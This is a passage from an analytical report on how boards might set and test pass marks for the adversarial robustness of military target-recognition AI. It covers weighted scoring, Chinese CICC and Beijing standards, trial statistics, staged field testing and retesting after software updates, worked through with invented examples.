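| Total with a weight of 0.1 on robustness | 0.875 | 0.862 |
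| Total with a weight of 0.2 on robustness | 0.800 | 0.844 |
| Separate minimum of 0.5 for robust accuracy | Fails | Passes |

With a robustness weight of 0.1, A's total is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, and A wins. If the weight is doubled to 0.2, B wins. A fails a separate robustness minimum of 0.5 under either weight.

The two totals are equal when the weight is about 0.123. In AHP, A has the higher total if the expert judges clean accuracy eight times as important as robust accuracy, and B does if the expert judges it seven times as important. Few experts could explain why they chose one ratio over the other.

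The result also depends on how the indicators are scaled. The software by Ma and colleagues can weight the raw indicators directly or normalise them first. One common form of normalisation gives the best candidate 1 and the worst 0 on each indicator. A would then score 1 for clean accuracy and 0 for robust accuracy, while B would score the reverse. A would win by 0.8 to 0.2 even with a weight of 0.2 on robustness, because normalisation makes a gap of 7 points in clean accuracy count as much as a gap of 50 points in robust accuracy. A requirement that specifies only the weights therefore doesn't determine which candidate wins.

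### Multiplying instead of adding

Weapons evaluators also use a method that multiplies. The ADC method calculates effectiveness from availability, dependability and capability:

*E* = *A* × *D* × *C*.

Availability (*A*) is the chance that the equipment works when a mission begins, dependability (*D*) is the chance that it keeps working, and capability (*C*) is how well it does the job while it works. Effectiveness is the product of the three, so equipment with values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 has an effectiveness of 0.684. For equipment that can be partly broken, *A* becomes a list of the chances of starting in each condition, *D* becomes a table of the chances of moving from one condition to another, and *C* becomes a list of how well the equipment performs in each condition.

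Yan and Li (2024), of PLA Unit 92941 and the National University of Defense Technology, apply this to trials in *Research on Multi Indicator Evaluation Method of Equipment Test*. They use ADC for combat effectiveness and add separate models for how well equipment suits combat conditions and the wider force. Their worked example uses an imaginary piece of equipment and omits the calculated results, but they report initial use of the method in tests of several types of real equipment.

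Adversarial attacks don't fit easily under availability or dependability. A fooled classifier hasn't broken down. It keeps running and produces labels, so a log of crashes and repairs would record a perfectly healthy system. The damage belongs under capability, and only shows up there if somebody measures capability during an attack. If systems A and B both have an availability of 0.90 and a dependability of 0.95, the results are:

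| Source of the capability figure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Robust accuracy | 0.17 | 0.60 |

Several authors have adapted ADC to account for the enemy or the test setting. In *Modified ADC method and its application for weapon system effectiveness evaluation*, Liu and Li (2017) adjust it for weapon type-approval tests because they find the traditional division into conditions misrepresents how usable a weapon is. In *An operational effectiveness evaluation method for surface warships*, Fang and Guo (2023) of PLA Unit 91404 grade the intensity of combat and the electromagnetic environment, and apply their method to a ship's air defence. In *Efficiency Evaluation Research of Missile Weapon System Based on the ADC-Ⅱ Model*, Xia, Liu and colleagues at the Rocket Force University of Engineering add coefficients for battlefield confrontation and operator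 skill.

A confrontation coefficient helps predict how much a tough opponent will reduce performance. But if an evaluator applies the same coefficient of 0.8 to models A and B, both scores fall by a fifth and the ranking stays the same. The coefficient would reflect adversarial robustness only if the evaluator measured it by attacking each model.

Evaluators can also combine scores in an index system by raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. With a weight of 0.1 on robustness, A gets 0.95^0.9 × 0.20^0.1, or about 0.81, and B gets about 0.86. With the same weight, B ranked below A under addition but ranks above it under multiplication, because a very low score reduces the product more than the sum.

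### The case for a weighted total

Weapons involve compromises, and a weighted total lets a board make them openly. For example, the board might sensibly accept slightly lower robustness in return for much better recognition in fog. The total also rises with any improvement in robustness, whereas under a minimum of 0.5, a model at 0.49 fails and models at 0.51 and 0.90 pass equally.

The weight on robust accuracy can also be read as the share of targets the enemy will disguise, because the weighted total of clean and robust accuracy then equals overall accuracy. A weight of 0.1 is therefore a forecast that the enemy will disguise one target in ten, and B is the better choice if the true share is above about 12 percent. Intelligence officers can debate that forecast much more productively than a committee can debate whether robustness is seven or eight times less "important" than accuracy.

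But the enemy can disguise more targets after learning what works. If it disguised 60 percent of them, system A would correctly classify only half of all targets, while system B would still correctly classify about 77 percent.

### The case for a separate minimum

The main reason to set a minimum is to stop a developer from making up for a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere. If robustness has a weight of 0.1 and clean accuracy 0.9, one extra percentage point of clean accuracy offsets a loss of nine points of robust accuracy. A developer under pressure will make whichever improvement is easier, and hardening a model often lowers its clean accuracy somewhat, so a weighted total may discourage hardening.

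A minimum is also easier to check than a total, which can hide where a problem lies. *Research on evaluation for equipment data* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an example from the People's Armed Police, uses a six-layer tree to score support capability in a simulated assessment. The total is 77.5, a pass, but someone who saw only that number couldn't tell whether every branch was mediocre or one was terrible. Reporting robust accuracy separately, with its own minimum, would show whether a model was robust enough, and nobody could make a failing model pass by adjusting the weights.

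Chinese target recognition has a precedent for setting a separate requirement for one measurement. He et al. describe testing whether an algorithm meets the recognition rate in its contract, as well as methods for combining many indicators. A contract could also set a minimum for robust accuracy if it specified the attack.

It is fair to object that a minimum is arbitrary, since the 0.5 in the example is no better justified than a weight of 0.1. A minimum can also exclude the best product for some jobs. System A would be a good choice for sorting archived satellite pictures of an opponent who did not know the software existed, but a blanket minimum would rule it out.

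For weapons that face an active opponent, it is probably better to apply the minimum first and then use the weighted total to rank the models that pass. The minimum would guard against an enemy who attacks more often than expected. Among the models that are hard enough to fool, the total could still rank those with better ordinary accuracy higher. If no candidate passed, the board would have to delay the weapon, restrict its use or openly waive the requirement. If the board used only a weighted total, it could approve system A without noticing that it faced this choice.

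## Where to set the pass mark

The minimum of 0.5 used to reject system A was an invented number. A board setting a real minimum would have to find a figure it could defend, then decide how much testing is enough to show that a product has reached it.

### Four kinds of pass mark

The simplest pass mark is an absolute score, such as a robust accuracy of at least 0.70 under a stated attack. The developer knows what to aim for, and the tester needs no other system for comparison. But the score depends on the test images as well as the model. If testers replace clear images with distant, hazy ones, the same model's score might fall from 0.75 to 0.60, so an absolute pass mark has to specify the image set, the attack and the attack's budget.

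A board can instead limit the drop from clean accuracy:

drop = clean accuracy − robust accuracy.

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC) includes this measure in its reliability standard, using the average robust accuracy over several kinds of disturbance. Harder images lower both clean and robust accuracy, so the drop between them depends less on the choice of images. But the measure can favour less accurate models. A model that falls from 0.60 to 0.50 loses 10 points, and one that falls from 0.95 to 0.75 loses 20. A limit of 15 points would accept the first model and reject the second, although the second is more accurate both with and without an attack. A developer could also meet the limit by making the model worse on unaltered images. A maximum drop should therefore be combined with a minimum clean accuracy.

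Testers can avoid choosing a number by requiring the new software to do at least as well under attack as the software it replaces. CICC recommends something similar for reliability in general. When a new model goes into service, its operators should compare it with the old one, for instance by running both on the same live inputs. Live inputs may contain no attacks, so to compare robustness a tester would need to attack both models and build the attack separately for each. Patterns computed against the old model may not work on the new one, which would then look robust only because the attack wasn't designed for it. The pass mark will also be low if the old software is poor. If the old software recognises 10 percent of attacked targets, a replacement that recognises 12 percent passes.

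A limit derived from mission risk starts from how much failure the board can accept. Suppose a mission needs software that recognises at least 90 percent of all targets, and the product's clean accuracy is 95 percent. If the enemy disguises a share *q* of the targets, the requirement is

(1 − *q*) × 0.95 + *q* × robust accuracy ≥ 0.90.

Solving for robust accuracy gives the pass mark:

| Share of targets disguised | Minimum robust accuracy |
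|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.90 |

At 5 percent, the software meets the requirement even if every disguise works. This method gives a reason for the pass mark, but the mark depends heavily on a forecast that the enemy can invalidate.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Missing a tank may waste a sortie, while labelling a bus as a tank may get its passengers killed, so a board might want separate limits for the two errors. CICC suggests choosing thresholds from a table of costs, and asks evaluators to weigh robustness results against the cost of the risk. It leaves the user to decide what cost is acceptable.

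For a weapon, the risk calculation looks like the best way to choose the pass mark, and an absolute score looks like the best way to state it in a contract. The military keeps its forecast secret, so a developer needs a target it can build to, such as "0.78 under this attack on these images".

### The closest published documents

Four Chinese documents from 2025 address adversarial attack and come close to setting a rule on robustness. Three are CICC standards for "complex intelligent systems": the reliability standard, *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* (2025) and *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025). The fourth is a draft from Beijing's market regulator (北京市市场监督管理局), *Technical specifications for security analysis of intelligent perception for unmanned platforms* (2025), which covers self-driving cars,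 drones and robots.

| Document | Status | Numbers relevant to an attack test | Minimum robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICC on reliability | Voluntary, in effect since 12 September 2025 | None, only formulas | None |
| CICC on functional safety | Voluntary, in effect since 20 November 2025 | None, only formulas | None |
| CICC on testability | Voluntary, in effect since 20 November 2025 | Grade boundaries at 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, for testability | None |
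| 北京市市场监督管理局 on uncrewed platforms | Draft for public comment | At least 5 attack algorithms, 100 samples of each type (10 if a sensor captures them) and 3 rounds | None |

None of the four sets a minimum robustness score, and none is meant for weapons acceptance. The CICC standards do have links to the arms industry. All three list Beihang University first among their drafting organisations, which also include an ordnance industry software test centre and a shipbuilding research institute.

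A numerical pass mark could still exist elsewhere, such as in national civilian standards. The reliability standard's bibliography lists one on evaluating deep learning algorithms, GB/T 45225-2025. CICC has also issued standards on verification testing and effectiveness evaluation for uncrewed systems that work together.

The testability grades are the figures that a hurried reader is most likely to mistake for a robustness pass mark. Grade C, from 0.70, means that a system meets basic requirements, and a system below 0.60 fails the standard. But the grade is a weighted total of how well testers can observe, control and diagnose the system. One of its indicators is attack coverage:

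attack coverage = attack strategies carried out ÷ attack strategies planned.

A test scores 1.0 if the tester plans ten attacks and runs all ten, even if every attack succeeds. It also scores 1.0 if the tester plans only two weak attacks and runs both. A model that is easy to fool could therefore earn a high grade because the tester ran every planned attack.

The Beijing draft specifies how much testing to do but not what result counts as a pass. Besides the attack samples, it requires at least ten ordinary scenes with 100 samples each, and at least two kinds of interference for each type of sensor data. It defines the attack success rate and states that a high rate may threaten the system's safety, but gives no threshold for a high rate. Its annex lists 18 attacks and notes which are weak, but the main text lets the tester pick any five.

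### Averaging over attacks

The reliability standard comes closest to setting an acceptance criterion. Its clause on adversarial training uses the mean result over several attacks as the final acceptance measure. Elsewhere it defines a stricter measure, the all-pass rate, which counts an image only if the model gets it right under every disturbance in the test.

Mean robust accuracy can be much higher than the all-pass rate, which is the share of images the model gets right under every attack. Suppose a tester runs three attacks on 100 images, and each attack fools the model on 30 of them. Robust accuracy is 0.70 under each attack, so the mean is 0.70. If all three attacks fool the model on the same 30 images, the all-pass rate is also 0.70. If each attack fools it on a different 30, only 10 images survive all three attacks and the all-pass rate is 0.10. In that case, an enemy who can choose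 the right attack for each target would succeed 90 percent of the time against a model with a mean score of 0.70.

The mean also rises when someone adds a weak attack. If a model scores 0.40 under PGD, adding a single-step attack on which it scores 0.80 lifts the mean to 0.60. The all-pass rate can only stay the same or fall as testers add attacks, so the developer gains nothing by padding the list. It is the better acceptance measure for a weapon.

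### Who has to follow a standard

China's Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, makes only mandatory national standards binding on everyone. The Beijing draft would become a local standard, which is a recommendation. A standard from a society such as CICC binds the society's members if they agree to adopt it, and anyone else may adopt it voluntarily. A company that publicly declares that it follows a standard must meet it, and faces civil liability if its products fall short. Even so, a company that declared the CICC reliability standard would not be committing to any particular robust accuracy. The standard also mostly presents its attack tests as methods that a tester "may use" (可采用).

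The law leaves military standards to separate rules from the State Council and the Central Military Commission. Their 1984 measures on military standardisation describe a national military standard, or GJB (国家军用标准), as one that research, production and use across the defence sector must share. Every department concerned must follow a GJB strictly once it is issued, and must request a delay if it cannot. Later rules may have changed the details, but a minimum robust accuracy in a GJB would carry more weight than one in a CICC standard.

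Some information about GJBs is public. *Normalized Naming of Military Standards* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses the numbers and titles of several, on subjects from explosives testing to the classification of war wounds. Hu and colleagues work at a metrology centre of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs nuclear weapons. According to their article, GJB 0.1A—2024, a standard on how to write standards, took effect in 2025 and sorts military standards into types. One type covers methods of assessment, and another covers requirements, including permissible limits, where a general pass mark would fit. The article does not discuss AI or establish whether any GJB covers adversarial attacks.

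A pass mark may be set in the requirements for an individual weapon rather than in a GJB. Hu and colleagues point out that an earlier GJB treats a product's "technical requirements" as a separate kind of document, which supports ordering, delivery and acceptance but is not a military standard. Under the 1984 measures, the department that will use a new product proposes its tactical and technical indicators. The PLA could therefore set a robustness score for one drone or missile without writing a general rule. Such a score would appear only in that weapon's papers, which outsiders are unlikely to see.

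Military testers can also use civilian standards. The Standardization Law encourages the armed forces to adopt suitable ones, and *Research on the Application of GB/T 25000.51—2016 in Military Software Quality* (Yang and Zhao, 2024) shows how to test military software against a civilian software quality standard. A PLA buyer could similarly cite the CICC formulas in a contract, but would have to set the pass mark.

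### How many trials a number needs

Whoever supplies the number also has to say how much evidence will count as reaching it. Suppose a board wants a success rate of at least 90 percent, and the trials are independent. If the true rate were exactly 90 percent, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

A system with a success rate of 90 percent or lower would succeed in 29 straight trials less than 5 percent of the time. Testers therefore say that 29 trials without a failure support a success rate of at least 90 percent at 95 percent confidence. Twenty-eight trials are just short of enough, since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052.

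Stricter pass marks require many more trials. Supporting a rate of 99 percent takes 299 trials without a failure. To show that no more than one bus in 1,000 is taken for a tank, the board needs 2,995 trials without that mistake. Testers can run that many on stored images but could hardly do so with real vehicles. The Beijing draft calls for only ten samples of each type when a sensor has to capture them, and ten successes out of ten support a rate of 74 percent.

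Under the draft's three rounds, 100 images still amount to 100 trials, not 300, because a fixed model will normally give the same answer each time it receives the same stored image.

A short test is also hard on good products. The board can allow some failures if it runs more trials, and the table shows how often systems of different quality would then pass:

| Trials | Failures allowed | True rate 90% | True rate 95% | True rate 99% |
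|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 98% |

All three plans protect the buyer equally well against a system with a true rate of 90 percent. But the 29-trial plan rejects a system with a true rate of 95 percent more than three times out of four, so a developer might reasonably offer to pay for the extra trials.

With larger samples, the question is usually whether a score is far enough above the mark. Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 attacked images right and the pass mark is 0.84. The measured score is 0.85, but another 1,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different result. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is roughly

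0.85 − 1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.83.

The test therefore supports a rate of at least 0.83, but not of at least 0.84. To establish 0.84, the model would have needed about 860 correct answers, or the same 85 percent on roughly 3,600 images. A requirement written only as "0.84" could lead to a dispute, because the developer will cite the measured score and a cautious buyer will cite the lower bound. If the board uses the measured score, a model whose true rate is exactly 0.84 will pass about half the time.

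Comparing a new model with an older system requires a different calculation, because only the images on which the two disagree can help show which is better. Suppose the new model alone is right on 60 images and the old model alone on 50. The new one leads by 10, but if the two were equally good, it would lead by at least that much by chance about one time in five.

These calculations assume independent trials, but images from the same flight share the same light, weather and terrain. Suppose the 1,000 images come from 20 flights of 50 images each, and results within a flight have a correlation of 0.1, which is fairly weak. The test then provides about as much information as 170 independent images, and the lower bound falls from 0.83 to about 0.80. Consecutive video frames would probably be more strongly correlated.

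### An enemy who chooses the case

Confidence bounds account for chance in the sampling of test cases. They estimate how well a model will do on more cases of the same kind, in the same proportions, but an enemy has no reason to keep to those proportions.

Suppose the 1,000 images cover 20 combinations of viewing angle and background, with 50 images of each. The model is right every time in 17 combinations and wrong every time in the other three, so it gets 850 images right. The lower bound of 0.83 is correct for an enemy whose vehicles appear in all 20 combinations equally often. An enemy who discovers the three bad combinations can park so that its vehicles appear only in those, and the model's success rate drops to zero.

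The perfect run of 29 has the same gap, since random draws can easily miss a rare condition that an enemy would look for. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent would not help much, because it protects only against an unlucky sample. Reporting the worst combination separately would partly help, if each combination gets enough trials. With 20 combinations, showing a 90 percent rate in every one takes at least 29 trials in each, or 580 in all, and that still covers only the combinations somebody thought to include.

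### Why a measured score is an upper limit

Even for a fixed set of images, an attack test cannot show that a model is as robust as its score. A model truly withstands attack on an image only if no change within the budget makes it fail. An attack tries some of those changes. When it finds an error, it proves that the model is vulnerable on that image. When it finds none, a harmful change may still exist that the attack missed. Therefore

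true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any one attack.

Suppose an attack fools the model on 150 of 1,000 images, for a score of 0.85. A better attack, with the same limit on how much it can change each image, fools the same model on those 150 and 200 more, which lowers the score to 0.65. The lower bound of 0.83 from the first test was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the first attack.

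CICC's functional safety standard instead presents adversarial testing as a way to assess the lower limit (下限) of a model's robustness, and CICC's reliability standard uses the same term for the single-step attack, which is usually the weaker choice. The wording is understandable, since a model normally scores lower under attack than under random noise. But an approval board that read 0.85 as a lower limit would expect the model to score at least that well against any enemy attack within the budget, which the test does not guarantee. The functional safety standard has reviewers check whether testers used attacks currently regarded as strong in the field. Strong attacks bring the measured score closer to the true one, but the true score may still be lower.

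Failing an attack test is much stronger evidence about a model than passing one. If a model gives 850 correct answers out of 1,000 under attack, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its accuracy is about 0.87, so it fails a pass mark of 0.90. The developer cannot object that the attack was too weak, because a stronger one could only lower the score.

To approve a model just as firmly, a board would need a mathematically proven lower bound on the model's accuracy under attack. The reliability standard includes methods for this. Suppose a model has a certified accuracy of 0.60 and scores 0.85 under the best available attack. Leaving sampling error aside, it passes a mark of 0.55 and fails a mark of 0.90, and no later attack can change either result. If the mark is 0.75, the evidence doesn't show whether the model passes.

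Many decisions would probably fall into that middle range, because proofs for large networks tend to guarantee only low minimum scores. The board could give an independent team a fixed time to find a better attack, and approve the model if its score stayed above the pass mark. The approval should list the attacks and the date, and require a new test when a stronger attack appears. A developer may object that this changes the requirement after delivery, so the contract would have to specify in advance who pays for the retest and any repair.

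## At which stage of testing the attacks belong

A tester can attack recognition software with altered files on a computer, with a painted vehicle on a range, or by letting an opposing force decide when to use the paint. Tests with altered files are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, but they leave out the camera, the crew and the mission. Field attacks can include all three, but testers have time for only a few. Chinese specialists have published several test sequences that move from cheap tests to realistic ones, and most don't include adversarial examples.

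### Published test sequences

CICC's standard on verification testing for uncrewed systems that work together has the clearest sequence of test stages. It took effect on 29 September 2025 and covers drones, ground vehicles and boats. Testers start with digital simulation and move on to hardware-in-the-loop trials, in which real hardware receives simulated signals. They finish with real vehicles in the field. The system has to pass a review at the end of each stage before the next one begins.

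None of the tests involves searching for inputs that fool the recognition model. They do include communication delays of up to two seconds, loss of satellite navigation, failed vehicles, and conditions from clear daylight to fog at night. In the field, the vehicles also carry out *duikang* tasks such as surrounding a moving target or working under electronic jamming.

The nearest thing is a simulated network attack, after which testers count how much data arrived intact. CICC's companion standard on effectiveness evaluation turns the count into an index:

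intrusion tolerance = valid data ÷ total data.

A printed pattern on a tank would leave this index at a perfect 1, because the camera takes a genuine picture of the pattern and the drone transmits it correctly. The pattern would instead lower the recognition rate, which is the number of targets recognised correctly divided by the number present, but only if testers put patterned targets in the scene. The same standard gives 0.8 as an example of the minimum score a system might need before combat use. That figure is for judging how threatening an enemy is, and the standard specifies no adversarial attack for it, so a pass mark for robustness is still missing.

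Liang and colleagues, at the Air Force Engineering University, came closer in their 2020 review of swarm testing. They divide testing into tests of the network, the algorithms and the swarm's capabilities. For algorithms they propose at least four steps: choose indicators for a particular combat setting, build a dataset from real and simulated scenes, run the algorithm in simulation under extreme conditions, and try it in an operational test. One aim is to find samples that make the algorithm fail, which is almost a description of adversarial testing, but they give no method for finding them. In their simulation of a deliberate attack on two networks of 100 drones, the attacker removes drones but does not alter the inputs to those that remain.

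Two other proposals concentrate on the means of testing, and neither abstract mentions adversarial attack. *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare* (Zhong, Zhang and Wu, 2024) divides a tank's operational test into subsystems and repeats a cycle of modelling, testing and verification to make the digital models more credible. *Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers whole systems of intelligent equipment, which can behave in ways that their separate parts do not. It discusses indicators, test methods and building intelligent test ranges, and recommends research on test standards and theory, training for specialists, and integrated development.

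CICC's testability standard lists an assessment of adversarial robustness during model development and training, and adversarial tests during integration and system testing. At deployment, testers replay recorded inputs and check compliance, but the standard lists no further attacks. CICC has also published a test sequence that reaches the field without adversarial examples.

### One recognition module, step by step

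Combining these documents with the official approval stages gives a sequence of six steps. The example used here is an invented drone module, with invented results, that classifies vehicles in camera images as tanks, trucks or buses. The table shows which parts of the sequence have a published Chinese basis.

| Step | Basis for the step | Basis for an attack at this step | Decision the result could support |
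|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm test | Liang and colleagues; CICC on testability | CICC on testability | Repair the model or continue |
| Simulation | CICC on verification; Zhong and colleagues | CICC lists attacks for system testing in general; details are illustrative | Which patterns to build |
| Hardware-in-the-loop trial | CICC on verification | Same as for simulation | Whether to begin field trials |
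| Range trial | CICC on verification | Illustrative | Whether the design meets its specifications |
| Operational test | Official sequence | Illustrative | Field, restrict or refuse |
| In-service assessment | Official sequence | Illustrative | Repair, restrict or return to an older version |

In the algorithm test, the tester has the model's weights and thousands of stored images, so they can run both white-box and black-box attacks. Shen and colleagues ran this kind of test on their radar model. The tester records clean accuracy, robust accuracy at several attack strengths, and the images on which the model fails. CICC also wants testers to keep the attack samples and settings so that others can repeat the result.

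A strict stage review would stop a module that failed here. If the module failed only against a white-box attack, the board could instead record the failure, let the module continue, and have testers test it against a more realistic attacker in simulation.

Simulation lets the tester wrap a pattern around a digital tank and view it from many distances and angles. Duan and colleagues built a simulated three-dimensional scene partly to make comparisons between attacks fair and repeatable. Simulation can also include the software that acts on the model's answers. Suppose the drone reports a tank when the model sees one in at least three of five video frames. If the model recognises the tank in 70 percent of frames, the drone reports it about 84 percent of the time. If a pattern cuts the figure to 30 percent of frames, the drone reports the tank only about 16 percent of the time. (This assumes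 that errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real errors would tend to cluster.)

Testers can use these results to choose which patterns to print. Zhong and colleagues' calibration cycle could help, but a digital tank that moves and fires realistically may still reflect light unrealistically. Testers would need to calibrate the simulated images as well as the tank's performance.

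In a hardware-in-the-loop trial, the module runs on the drone's own processor and receives a simulated camera signal. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small processor, for instance by rounding its weights, and compression can change which attacks work. CICC's reliability standard requires compressed models to still meet the acceptance threshold, and its testability standard calls for comparing robustness before and after compression.

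Large searches are slow at this step. If the processor handles 30 images a second, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes more than five minutes per image, and 100 images take over nine hours. It makes more sense to replay the strongest patterns from simulation and add a short new search. The tester watches for changed labels, delays and missed alarms. If the results differ sharply from those of the algorithm test, engineers should find out why before the drone flies.

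On the range, testers can print the pattern and put it on a real vehicle. CICC's standard describes a site of at least two by two kilometres, with instruments on some targets to record their true positions. Testers could compare a plain tank, a tank with a random pattern in the same colours, and a tank with the optimised pattern. If the drone first recognised them at 1,800, 1,600 and 700 metres respectively, ordinary camouflage would account for 200 metres of the lost recognition range, and optimising the pattern to exploit the model's errors would account for another 900.

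Testing a single optimised pattern on three vehicles, in three kinds of weather and from four directions, with ten passes for each combination, takes 360 passes. That is too many for range trials to be a practical way to search for new patterns, but they are a good way to check whether the module meets a specification such as "recognise a disguised tank at 1,000 metres".

In the operational test, an opposing force decides where to put the patterned vehicles and when to move them. *On the Construction of Marine Unmanned Test and Training System*, a 2024 paper on sea trials, plans a dedicated "Blue force" for tests and training that could play this part. Blue would need a copy of the module, time to study it, and specialists who know how to attack it. Without the specialists, it would probably use ordinary camouflage.

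The results are harder to interpret because jamming, weather and crew decisions all change at once. *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system* (Jin and Bao, 2026) describes traditional analysis as poorly suited to test data from military intelligent systems and proposes using large language models and causal inference. More simply, testers could remove the pattern from a random half of the runs and compare the two halves to estimate its effect on the mission.

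In-service assessment can cover patterns that did not exist when the board approved the drone, including any that troops find on enemy vehicles. Units can also record how crews react to a doubtful label and which software version each drone carries.

### Adding a painted tank to a range trial

*Construction method of equipment operational test indicator system based on UAF* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2025), cited earlier under its Chinese title, finds that some operational tests amount to performance tests in an extreme environment. It attributes this to the indicators used. Adding a patterned tank and some jamming to a range test would not make it an operational test if testers measured only recognition rate. They would learn how well the equipment works in harsh conditions, but not whether it helps a force carry out its mission.

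Their remedy is to start with the mission and break it into small "meta-tasks". Each meta-task links part of the equipment to an intended effect, a battlefield environment and a capability, and the indicators follow from those links. The example is a reconnaissance drone with six meta-tasks, from searching an area to sending back intelligence. For recognising targets on the water, the environment includes enemy jamming, fire and camouflage, and the indicators are the time taken to find a target and the probability of finding it. The drone's task completion rate and survival rate are also indicators for all six meta-tasks.

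The same delay in recognition can have very different effects on a mission. Suppose a pattern raises the time to recognise a missile launcher from 10 seconds to 3 minutes, and a strike takes another 2 minutes to arrive. If the launcher drives away after 4 minutes, the strike hits it without the pattern but misses it with the pattern. If the launcher stays for 20 minutes, the strike arrives in time either way. A range trial would record the same delay in both cases.

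The crew's decisions also affect the outcome. In Chen's wargame, Blue sent its drone closer to a disguised target and lost it to air defences. A test that fixes the drone's route in advance cannot show that loss.

*Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025), a review from the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and Northwestern Polytechnical University, treats extreme conditions on a real test aircraft as essential for showing that AI for air combat is reliable, and proposes ground verification before flight. This position is compatible with Cui's, although the two seem at first to disagree. Extreme conditions can expose weaknesses that a mild test would miss. A patterned tank on a range is a useful performance test for the same reason, but the board shouldn't count it as evidence about the mission.

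Even a well-designed operational test could miss adversarial attacks. Cui and colleagues' drone example includes enemy camouflage, but their abstract and indicators do not require Blue, the side playing the enemy, to search for the model's errors. Blue could meet their requirements with nets and ordinary paint. A test plan would have to assign Blue the search as a separate task.

### What retraining can undo

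Approval applies to a particular version of the software. Retraining changes the model's weights, and the new version may be less robust even if it is more accurate.

The toy classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose retraining raises its margin from 1.5 to 2.0 but also doubles the combined size of its weights. The new version looks more secure on the unaltered image, but an attack of three grey levels, which the old version withstood, now lowers the score by about 2.35. That is more than the margin, so the classifier labels the vehicle as background.

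Ordinary retraining rewards right answers on ordinary images, so it gives the developer no reason to expect the model to stay robust. Replaying the attack images from the approval test is a useful first check, but the tester also has to search for new attacks against the retrained weights.

CICC's *Technical requirements for maintainability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) cites several national military standards, and an aircraft design institute in Shenyang helped draft it. It has detailed rules for updates. Its methods include running the new version alongside the old one on live inputs without acting on the new version's answers, and releasing the update to a small group first. Developers also need a way to return to the previous version if the update fails.

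The same standard lists checks on a repaired model's accuracy, speed, resource use, false detections and performance across different scenes. The list does not include an adversarial attack, although the standard calls for adversarial validation in the test phase and defines a success rate for repairs after such attacks. A developer could therefore run every listed check on an update and still miss a loss of robustness.

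CICC's testability standard requires repeat verification after a system update, model retraining or a change in the environment. But this verification concerns testability, so a retrained model could pass it and still be much easier to fool than the old one.

In *Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose testing a system throughout its life. Their design links a virtual battlefield to a physical one, stages contests between Red and Blue forces, and repeats evaluation as the system improves. Their abstract does not mention adversarial examples, but these repeated evaluations would be a natural time to attack each new version with them.

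### Every update or only defined changes

Retesting after every update is the simplest rule to enforce because nobody has to decide whether a change is important, and a developer cannot avoid a test by calling a new model a minor correction. The difficulty is the time it takes. Suppose the module is updated every two weeks, or 26 times a year. If a digital attack takes a day and a range trial takes three weeks, a year's updates would require 26 days of digital attacks and 78 weeks of range trials.

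Retesting only after changes on a defined list saves most of that time. The list could include new weights, compression, a new processor or camera, and changes to the software that prepares the images. It should also cover changes outside the module, such as a move to a different climate or the discovery of a stronger attack. A new map display would need no attack test if the model and image-processing files were identical to the approved ones.

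Small losses can build up even with a clear list. Suppose the rule requires a full retest only if robust accuracy falls by more than three percentage points from the previous version. Ten updates that each lose two points would lower robust accuracy from 0.72 to 0.52 without triggering a retest. The developer should therefore compare each version with the one the board approved.

Frequent testing also produces more wrong passes and failures by chance. Suppose the pass mark is 0.70, testers use 1,000 fresh images each time, and the board goes by the measured score. A model with a true robust accuracy of 0.72 would fail about 8 percent of the time, or roughly twice in 26 updates. A model at 0.68 would pass about 9 percent of the time, so a developer who submitted it ten times would have about a 60 percent chance of at least one pass. A board that allows resubmissions should combine the results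 of all attempts instead of accepting the best one.

The most practical rule is probably to match the retest to the change. Digital attacks take little enough effort to repeat whenever the weights or image processing change. A new processor or compressed model also needs a hardware trial, and a new camera or a clear drop in the digital score justifies another range test. The operational test needs repeating when the drone gets a new mission or crews have to use it differently.

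In wartime, there may not be time even for this. If the enemy has found a pattern that fools the current software, waiting weeks for a range trial means flying with that software in the meantime. A commander could release the update after testing it against digital attacks, keep the old version available, and send the new one to the range as soon as possible.

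## Whether digital scores predict battlefield performance

A commander who releases a software update after it has been tested only against digital attacks is relying on the digital robustness score to predict how the software will perform in battle. The predictive validity of such scores, meaning how well they predict performance in the conditions that matter, has rarely been checked.

Many published scores come from altered files. *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense*, a typical case from a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, reports an average attack success rate of 78.86 percent against a popular family of detectors on a set of aircraft images, and offers the result as a reference for evaluating robustness. A board can use that number to predict anything about a battle only if four conditions hold. An enemy must be able to build what the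 altered data represents. Errors on single images must add up to a lost or false track. The bad track must change what the weapon does, and that change must affect the outcome of the mission.

Some of the effect can disappear at each step. Suppose an attack fools a model on 90 percent of images, 60 percent of those successes survive when somebody paints the pattern on a vehicle, half of the survivors break the track, and 40 percent of the broken tracks ruin the mission. The attack then ruins

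0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent of missions, although the model's robust accuracy was only 10 percent. But this product includes only failures that start with the tested attack. An enemy who does something else causes failures that the digital score never counted.

### From altered data to a painted object

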